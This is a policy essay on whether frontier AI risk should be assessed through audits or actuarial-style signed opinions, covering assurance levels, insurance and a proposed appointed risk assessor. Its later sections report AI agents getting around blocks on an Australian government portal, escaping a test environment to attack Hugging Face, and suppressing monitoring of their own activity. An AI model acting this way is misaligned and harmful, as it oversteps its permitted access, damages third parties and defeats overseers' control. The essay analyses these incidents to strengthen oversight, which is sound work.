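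Actuaries also depend on accountants to check the claims data behind their estimates. But NAIC's guidance warns that the two professions often check different data. Accountants generally test the current year's payments, while actuaries use cumulative payments going back many years. At the builders' insurer, an accountant might confirm this year's £2 million without testing the older records that produced the 20% average. Actuaries must therefore reconcile the data they used with the insurer's published claims history and explain any material differences.

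The same gap could arise at a frontier AI developer. An auditor might verify the newest model's test results, while the assessor uses unchecked results from five older models to estimate how scores relate to real attacks. A clean audit would then give the assessor's estimate more credibility than it deserved.

American actuaries must also disclose when a non-actuary's model supports a material part of the reserve, naming that person and describing the analysis. From 2026, the confidential report behind the opinion must also state how much of the reserve depends on that work and whether the actuary reviewed it. An AI risk assessor could similarly disclose that, say, 70% of the estimated risk came from an outside biologist's model whose assumptions the assessor had not reviewed. A regulator would then know where to direct questions, though the disclosure would not make the model any better.

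### Which form fits which task

| Question about a frontier developer | Better form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did it follow its own safety policy? | Audit | The policy supplies the rules, and the company's records supply the evidence |
| Do its security controls operate? | Audit | An auditor can inspect the controls and try to get past them |
| Were its capability tests sound? | Both | An auditor can repeat a test, but someone must judge what the result implies |
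| How likely is a catastrophe? | Actuarial opinion | No rule or record settles the answer |

The boundary is less clear in practice. Suppose a developer's policy allows it to release a model only if the risk of catastrophe is "low". An auditor can confirm that the safety committee met, read the test results and recorded the risk as "low" before the release. But if the auditor also has to decide whether the risk was low, the audit includes an estimate, as an insurer's audit does. The auditor should state in the report whether the audit covered only the committee's process or also the risk itself, since many readers will assume it covered both.

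The developer could avoid the problem by writing a more precise policy, such as "no release without extra safeguards if the model solves more than half of these 200 tasks", which an auditor can easily check. However, whoever wrote the policy must already have judged that a model which solves half or fewer is safe enough. That judgment is still an estimate, and the person who made it may not have been asked to sign it.

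Security controls raise a different difficulty, because an auditor's sample can miss failures. Suppose two people must approve every access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief would need to copy. An auditor samples 60 accesses and finds that two people approved each one. If 5% of all accesses lacked this approval, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) that a sample of 60 included none of them. So a clean sample is good evidence only that the failure rate is below 5%. With 10,000 accesses a year, hundreds could still lack approval.

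An accountant can often accept that, because small errors in invoices usually add up to a small amount of money. But someone could steal the model in a single unapproved access. Financial materiality is judged by adding errors together, so it doesn't carry over well to controls where a single failure could do most of the harm. An auditor of those controls would need to examine every access automatically, or test whether the system makes unapproved access impossible.

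Capability tests show most clearly where an audit stops. An auditor can repeat a test and report that the AI model failed it, but a regulator wants to know whether the model lacks the ability. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a dangerous kind of attack, and that testers would discover the ability 70% of the time if the model had it. After a clean test, the chance that the model has the ability is:

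(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

The auditor can vouch for the clean test, and evidence from past audits might support the 70%. But the 20% is a judgement, and so is any estimate of how much harm the ability would cause. Somebody has to take responsibility for those two numbers, or regulators may treat a clean test as proof that the ability is absent.

### What audit proposals for AI ask for

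The most detailed audit proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own very uncertain guesses, and the last column shows when, as of January 2026, they expected each level to be feasible.

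| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditors could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
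| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody knows about | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1 they can query the AI model and read a limited number of internal documents, but they accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff. At AAL-3 they can examine any system or decision, and at AAL-4 several independent teams make unannounced inspections and use tamper-evident records of computer use. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

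An assurance level describes how confident the auditors are, not how safe the company is. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The sample conclusions in their paper are statements of fact. At AAL-2, for example, the auditors might report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. None of the samples includes a probability of harm, even at AAL-4.

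Deeper audits would still improve an assessor's estimate. In the example above, a clean result from a test that detects the ability 70% of the time reduced the probability from 20% to 7%. If a deeper audit raised the detection rate to 95%, a clean result would reduce the probability to about 1%. The assessor would benefit from the auditors' extra access without repeating their work.

The paper also describes errors that an assessor could easily make. Auditors might check a company's main product carefully and miss a riskier version that only its staff use. They might also test one configuration, only for the company to change it later by adding a tool or relaxing a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and want their conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on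 how large a change should trigger a new audit.

Another proposal relies on internal audit, a function that checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of AI models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards, while findings about governance last longest, because committees and lines of authority change less often. The paper cites an average of 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly opinion on an AI model could be about three releases out of date before the next opinion was issued.

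Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. An internal auditor could fill that role. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own, which seems right if outsiders are to rely on that assurance. But internal auditors may be better placed than a visiting team to notice when staff have stopped following a procedure.

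Compulsory audits have made less progress. California's legislature dropped yearly third-party audits from SB 53 before passing it. The most prominent recent commitment to audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

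Each company commits to monitoring its AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, engaging an outside auditor or evaluator, and setting up an independent board committee to receive the reports. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor or evaluator must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is the kind of question an auditor answers, and a company could fully meet the requirement without anyone estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

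A company could also satisfy the Accord without much of an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The four commitments set no minimum length or level of access for the outside review, so a three-week AAL-1 review might be enough. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the firms being audited will write the audit rules. According to the text, however, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

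### What the audit does better

One large advantage of audits is that governments could require them without first agreeing on probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy, could still support an audit of whether a developer's safeguards work. A regulator who doesn't know whether the risk is 0.04% or 15% can still use an auditor's finding that the safeguards were switched off.

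Clear criteria are another advantage, because two auditors who check the same approval records should reach the same answer. But accountants apply rules that other people wrote, whereas frontier developers mostly write their own safety policies. If a policy allows a release whenever the chief executive approves, a developer can comply with it and still release something dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would therefore also judge companies against regulations and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice would help more if the industry had agreed on what it is.

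The proposed independence rules for AI auditors are stricter than the British rules for appointed actuaries. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a developer they audit, keep auditing separate from consulting, and impose waiting periods on people who move between the two sides. A British chief actuary can be an employee of the insurer and own its shares.

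Some of these rules may be hard to apply to so few companies. Regulators in other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients of equal size to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter expected it to bind only 5 to 15 companies, so there might be room for only one or two such firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of clients.

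### Who chooses and pays

The audit's main weakness is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the verdict, an auditor may expect to lose next year's contract after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues accept that this has caused repeated problems in other industries. They call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and would require someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3.

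Appointed actuaries have the same weakness, since the insurer chooses and pays them too. It may do more damage in their case, because estimates are easier to distort than facts. If an auditor reports that two people approved an access when only one did, the records can show that the report is false. But an assessor who lowers an estimate from 0.8% to 0.4% under commercial pressure may still be well within the range of reasonable opinion, and no record would prove that the pressure was the reason. The case for strict independence rules is therefore stronger for AI risk assessors than for auditors.

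A regulator can choose the expert and still make the company pay. Under Minnesota law, if an insurer doesn't provide an acceptable report supporting its actuarial opinion, the state's insurance commissioner may hire another actuary to review the opinion at the insurer's expense. The reviewing actuary then doesn't owe the job to the insurer.

This power is only a fallback, and the commissioner can use it because there are plenty of other actuaries to hire. A regulator of frontier developers would have far fewer candidates, many of whom own shares in the companies they would review. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who have recently left a developer work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor. A lead assessor could similarly use them to explain how a test works, for example, but the probability estimate and the signature would still come from someone independent.

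## What keeps actuarial estimates honest: claims, capital and who pays for error

An independent signature can protect an estimate from pressure, and so can making sure that somebody loses money if the estimate is wrong. Insurers already face that loss, so actuaries' reliability may owe less to their credentials than to the conditions they work under. Claims expose bad estimates, insurers must hold capital against surprises, and supervisors act when the capital runs short. If this explanation is right, a legislature that copied only the examinations and the statutory office would miss much of what makes actuarial estimates reliable.

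### How claims correct a reserve

Suppose the builders' insurer sets aside £6 million, as its chief executive wants, instead of the £8 million its actuary recommended.

1. First-year profit is £2 million higher than it would have been.
2. In the second year the insurer pays another £2 million in claims, which brings the total paid to £4 million. Its records show that it has usually paid 40% of the eventual total by then, so the total again comes to £10 million. It still owes £6 million, but only £4 million of the reserve is left.
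3. The insurer adds £2 million to the reserve, which takes £2 million off second-year profit and cancels the earlier gain.
4. Its assets have fallen from £10 million to £8 million. After the £6 million reserve it has £2 million to spare, but it must hold £3 million.
5. The supervisor demands a plan to restore the capital. The owners have to put in money, or the insurer has to take on less risk.

The chief executive could still argue that the insurer is settling claims faster and has already paid half of an £8 million total. That argument gets harder to defend each year and becomes impossible once the last claim is settled. An actuary who resists pressure in the first year can therefore expect evidence of whose estimate was right, often while the same managers are still in their jobs.

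The correction can come too late. Long-term care insurers took decades to discover the full cost of their mistakes, and Equitable Life's customers paid for errors its managers made years earlier.

### Capital for a 1-in-200-year loss

Under Solvency II, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over the next year, which means covering a 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer that falls below this level has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to carry it out. An insurer that falls below a second, lower minimum and can't quickly get back above it loses its authorisation. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that this threat makes insurers work harder to prevent catastrophic losses.

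The storm insurer described earlier shows how the rule works. It expects a £10 million storm about once every five or six years and a £100 million storm once every 50 years. The chance of a year's losses exceeding £100 million is about 0.3%, and the chance of their reaching £100 million is 2%, so the 1-in-200 loss is £100 million. Now suppose its actuary decides that the large storm comes only once in 1,000 years. The 1-in-200 loss drops to £20 million, the cost of two small storms. It would stay there even if the large storm cost £100 billion, because the rule ignores the size of anything rarer than the cut-off. (A real calculation covers all of an insurer's risks together, including its investments.)

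So the capital requirement depends heavily on the actuary's estimate of rare events, which takes the longest to correct from claims. The invented range for the annual probability of an AI-enabled cyberattack, 0.04% to 15%, spans the 0.5% threshold. An insurer covering only that risk would need no capital for it if its actuary believed the low end, but enough to pay the whole loss if its actuary believed the high end.

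### Do insurers estimate rare disasters well?

If having money at stake improves estimates even without claims to learn from, insurers should have a better record on rare disasters than people with nothing to lose. The best evidence Trout cites comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that American insurers were assuming a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

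This is encouraging, but premiums also have to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so a frequency inferred from them will tend to be higher than the one insurers expect. An insurer that fears a low estimate could ruin it may also choose a high one without knowing much about reactors.

Their record on terrorism is much worse. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price dangers they have recognised fairly well, even with little data, but fail badly on dangers they haven't thought of. He adds that governments and markets didn't foresee the attacks either. Having money at stake seems to make people careful about risks they have identified,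 but it didn't lead insurers to identify catastrophic terrorism.

### When the developer bears only part of the harm

An AI risk assessor employed by a frontier developer would work in a different setting. If the assessor's estimate is too low, the developer releases its model and earns revenue from it straight away. Any catastrophe would mostly harm other people, and the developer's expected cost is roughly:

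chance of the catastrophe × chance that a court holds the developer liable × the smaller of the damage and what the developer can pay

A developer's financial stake in avoiding harm is weakest for the worst events, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi's reading of the company's filing for a public share offering. If the chance of liability is 50% (an invented figure), Anthropic would expect to bear 50% of the harm from a $1 billion incident, but only 13% (0.5 × 131 ÷ 500) of the harm from a $500 billion catastrophe.

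The chance of liability may be lower than that. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that AI developers are generally liable under current American law only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that plaintiffs can prove would have prevented the harm. Few such precautions exist for a new technology.

Trout thinks limited assets matter less than the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy without paying for it. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In his view, an insurer could correct some of these problems by charging for the risk every year, before any accident happens.

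### Proposals to supply the missing stake

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the few developers at the frontier. It would cover only specified catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more, and insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a captive's view of the risk would be as optimistic as its parent's.

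He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that could gain from such a law, though he says it did not fund the research. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few of them to offer perhaps a few hundred million dollars of cover, at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, and the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If the chance of a total loss were 0.8%, as in the earlier invented example, the expected claim would be $2.4 million. Most of the price would reflect the insurers' ignorance, so it would reveal little about the risk.

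AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, favors compulsory liability insurance over bills that would let developers choose and pay their own licensed verifiers. It cites American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates cars for safety. According to the essay, the ratings stay reliable because insurers pay the claims and so want accurate information.

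But car insurers also see huge numbers of crashes, so they would soon notice if highly rated cars kept hitting pedestrians. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have the same motive to be accurate but would lack that volume of evidence. It would also need somebody to examine the developers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers' inability to see how clients use and govern AI as the market's most fundamental failure. Fortune (2026) carries the opposing argument that independent verification would make an insurance market possible. The two proposals are compatible if the insurer rather than the developer chooses the verifier.

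All of this depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comment that insurance likely won't work without it, since an insurer pays only what its client owes. Trout adds that where courts judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry's best practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry can profit from keeping that practice poor, because better standards would make all its clients easier to sue. The mandate he proposes would almost certainly create such a monopoly, so it works best alongside strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

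Insurance could also discourage people from writing warnings down. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem reported internally. He meant this to give a voluntary safety agreement some force. But directors who could lose their cover over an assessor's memo would have a reason not to want it written.

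### What insurers sell now

Anthropic submitted its share-offering filing on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In a passage reproduced by the National Law Review, the company warns that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

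Companies list many remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning isn't an estimate of the risk. But it is consistent with what insurers offer. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, which is 5% of the property damage at which SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale isn't available anywhere.

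The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning policies neither include nor exclude it. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American general liability filings by mid-2026, across 49 states. Insurers have so far applied few of them, and Marsh, the largest broker, has said it will advise clients to avoid insurers that apply them. Some specialist AI policies also exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

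An insurer has little reason to estimate a risk it hasn't charged for, as with silent cover, or won't pay for, as with an exclusion.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues are more hopeful in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). They think insurers could offer cover for AI agents by 2030 with limits in the billions, but only if insurers share incident data and build common models of large losses. They expect conventional actuarial methods to fail because the technology changes faster than claims accumulate, and propose using test scores instead of claims data to set prices. They say cover for the most extreme risks, such as loss of control or the collapse of critical infrastructure, will need purpose-built institutions.

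The contributors include staff of AIUC, the insurers Generali and QBE, and the brokers Aon and Tysers, though not every contributor endorses every claim. All five companies could earn more from a larger market, which is a reason to discount the forecast for 2030. The contributors' doubts about extreme risks deserve more weight, although insurers would also benefit from a government guarantee for the worst losses.

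### Losses larger than any insurer's capital

One objection is that the prospect of paying claims gives insurers no reason to estimate the largest losses accurately. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and liability insurers at around $1.1 trillion, and the most cover that any one company can buy at about $20 billion. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether a catastrophe costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish them. Removing the limit would help little, because bankruptcy would still cap what the insurer paid.

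One reply is that the state should insure them and charge for it. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on risk models from independent experts. This would at least make larger runs more expensive, but computing power is a crude measure of danger, since two developers with very different safeguards could pay the same amount. And if the agency set the fee too low, taxpayers would bear the loss rather than the officials who approved the estimate.

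Another reply is to pool the risk. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would threaten to make insurance companies form a pool if they refused. Each developer in a mutual would help pay for the others' accidents, giving it a reason to object to a rival's careless release. The American nuclear pool, which followed a 1957 law, employs engineers who inspect reactors and adjust premiums to what they find. But it has not substantially increased its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. A mutual of frontier developers would also have few members, who compete fiercely and may share the same optimism about their technology.

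The catastrophe bonds described by AI Frontiers would avoid the problem of an insurer that can't pay, because investors put their money into a separate collateral fund in advance. Regulators could require a minimum amount of bonds as a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would then have a strong reason to study the risk, but only for losses up to the value of the bonds.

The last reply is that insurers don't need to price the worst events if they price smaller ones with the same causes. Trout argues that measures against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. Suppose AI agents cause 20 expensive break-ins a year at insured companies, and one in 2,000 such break-ins would turn into a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1% a year. If break-ins double, insurers will notice from their claims,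 raise premiums and demand better controls, and anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe can raise it to about 2%.

As with the cyber risk models, claims would soon test the number of break-ins but not the one-in-2,000 ratio. The ratio could also change without affecting claims, for example if a new model made each break-in more likely to spread. An assessor working for the insurer would have a strong financial reason to get the number of break-ins right, but almost none to do the same for the ratio.

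## What an appointed AI risk assessor would do, tested on events of 2026

Insurance gives an assessor little financial reason to get the chance of the worst events right, so a legislature that wanted careful estimates would have to require them. It could create an office of AI risk assessor at every frontier developer, modelled on the appointed actuary. No such office exists, so this section imagines one and tests the design against three events of 2026. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal in June and into the company Hugging Face in July, and in September OpenAI shelved a new model after internal tests.

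### The office, part by part

A British insurer picks its Chief Actuary, and the PRA approves the choice. For AI, the regulator should probably pick the assessor from a list of licensed assessors and bill the developer. With so few developers, each would soon learn which assessors were lenient and could pick one of those if allowed to choose. The assessor would serve a fixed term, hold no shares in the developer and have no part in running it, since Roy Ranson was both chief executive and appointed actuary at Equitable Life, which left nobody to check him.

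An actuary can sign for a reserve that relies partly on other experts' work, provided the actuary discloses this. An AI risk assessment draws on more fields, so it needs a team, but one named lead should sign it so that the regulator has someone to question. The other members could each certify their own part, as the experts behind Florida's hurricane models do.

Retrained actuaries would be a risky choice for lead assessor. Jackson and colleagues describe FAIR, a framework that splits cyber risk into the frequency of threats, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss. They call it the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk as actuaries would, but say that such frameworks assume human attackers and don't account for AI systems acting on their own. No human chose the target in either of the two break-ins of 2026, so an actuary who counted only human attackers would have missed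 both.

AI specialists make different mistakes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to how the survey framed its questions and thought the results gave little information about the overall level of risk. It also objected to the sample size, and an actuary should catch a sample that is too small.

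A mixed team therefore looks best. An AI specialist should probably lead it at first, because it is easier to bring in a statistician than to learn how frontier models fail. The actuary would sign separately for how the team combined its estimates and how uncertain the result is.

British law gives the actuary access to the insurer's books at all times. An appointed AI risk assessor would have similar access to unreleased models, training records and incident logs, and could talk to any employee. The law should list these rights, because the EU's Code asks only for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code doesn't define the term, and that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time.

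The assessor would also need computing power. OpenAI is spending over $500,000 a day to have its AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An assessor with the right to read those records but without the computing power to search them would find very little.

American actuaries sign their opinions once a year, which is too infrequent for frontier developers. Signing only at release would also be too late, because both break-ins happened during internal work. The assessor would sign every six months, and again before staff began using or testing a markedly more capable model. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar mix for audits, with periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance and extra ones after major releases or serious incidents.

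The opinion would have two parts. In the first, the assessor would vouch for the tests and safeguards and predict the number of smaller incidents, such as agents entering outside systems without permission. In the second, the assessor would either place the chance of a catastrophe in a defined band or give no opinion on it.

Comparing the prediction with the actual count would soon show whether the assessor understood the systems. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Suppose an assessor had predicted ten for the same period. In the Poisson model, a count that averages ten exceeds 20 less than once in 500 periods, so a count of 80 would reveal a serious error in the prediction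 without waiting for a catastrophe.

British actuaries must report suspected breaches, but AI laws contain few precise rules to breach, so the statute would have to list reportable events. SB 53 already gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but it counts loss of control only where someone dies or is injured, or where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The assessor's list would start lower:

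- an AI agent enters an outside system without permission;
- an AI model escapes from a test environment;
- an AI model disables or suppresses the monitoring of its own activity.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to do the last of these, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The assessor would have 72 hours from the first credible evidence, even if the facts were incomplete.

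The assessor would have the appointed actuary's legal protection for reports and the same duty to explain a departure. The developer would also need the regulator's consent to dismiss the assessor, because the assessor would have few other potential employers.

The protection should also cover employees who talk to the assessor. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, an assessor will learn mainly what managers want to share if its sources fear for their jobs.

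Actuaries answer to a professional body that can expel them. AI evaluators have no equivalent, but Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Such a body would also routinely inspect assessors' files. As with actuaries, one wrong estimate wouldn't be misconduct, but an assessor could lose their licence after a long run of bad incident predictions.

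### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still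 need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research, with a team of six for four months, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
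- Transluce will spend about six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that are only used internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships.

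Developers also have their own safety officers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, created a Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023 to see that the company keeps its safety commitments. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for adding an internal audit team. The team could also take reports from whistleblowers, but Schuett warns that senior managers can capture it.

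| | Appointed assessor (hypothetical) | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Internal safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Developer |
| Access | Set by law | Close to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Depends on the post |
| Can publish | Summary of the opinion | Yes, with narrow redactions | Varies by assessor | Usually only with the company's approval |
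| Duty to report to a regulator | Yes | None announced | None announced | None under the EU's Code |

The outside evaluators can tell the public what they found, which appointed actuaries mostly cannot do. They can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Assessors who each worked with one developer could not make such comparisons unless the regulator let them pool results. But the present arrangements are voluntary, and a company could let its arrangement lapse after an unwelcome report.

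### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, US time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around repeated blocks on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. It opened public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

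A duty to report could have shortened only part of that delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and sent its email on 10 September. So about 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and 29 afterwards. Under the 72-hour rule, the regulator would have heard about the breach by 15 August, 26 days before Australia did.

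OpenAI told Australian officials that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. A duty to report without waiting for proof would have settled in advance whether OpenAI should wait.

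The assessor probably wouldn't have found the breach much sooner by reading logs. If a team had checked a million runs at random out of two billion (an invented figure), it would have had a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the one with the breach. The assessor might have done better by testing the company's automatic monitoring. METR lists an exercise published in October in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. An assessor who had found such weaknesses in the spring could have refused to vouch for the monitoring, although OpenAI might have run the agent anyway.

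### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents over two and a half days. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day, so a duty to report the attack would have changed almost nothing.

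A duty to report earlier escapes might have mattered more. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the allegation is true, an assessor who had seen those signs would have had to report them within 72 hours, and the regulator could have asked why the tests were continuing. The duty would not have helped if nobody had noticed the signs.

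A duty to sign before the test would have forced somebody to estimate the chance of an escape. Suppose that chance was 1 in 1,000 for each test and the company ran 500 tests a year. The chance of at least one escape that year would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Actuaries routinely do this kind of calculation, but staff who approve tests one at a time may never do it. The result depends on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, though, and an assessor who trusted the test environment too much would have underestimated the chance of an escape and signed.

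The office would also have changed the investigation. OpenAI gave three outside researchers two days on site, then invited them back for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An assessor already on site could have started at once and stayed for months. But an assessor who had approved the test would be investigating their own mistake, so the regulator should send someone else to lead the inquiry and have the assessor supply the records.

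### The shelved model

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did this without an assessor, so a duty to sign would probably not have changed the decision.

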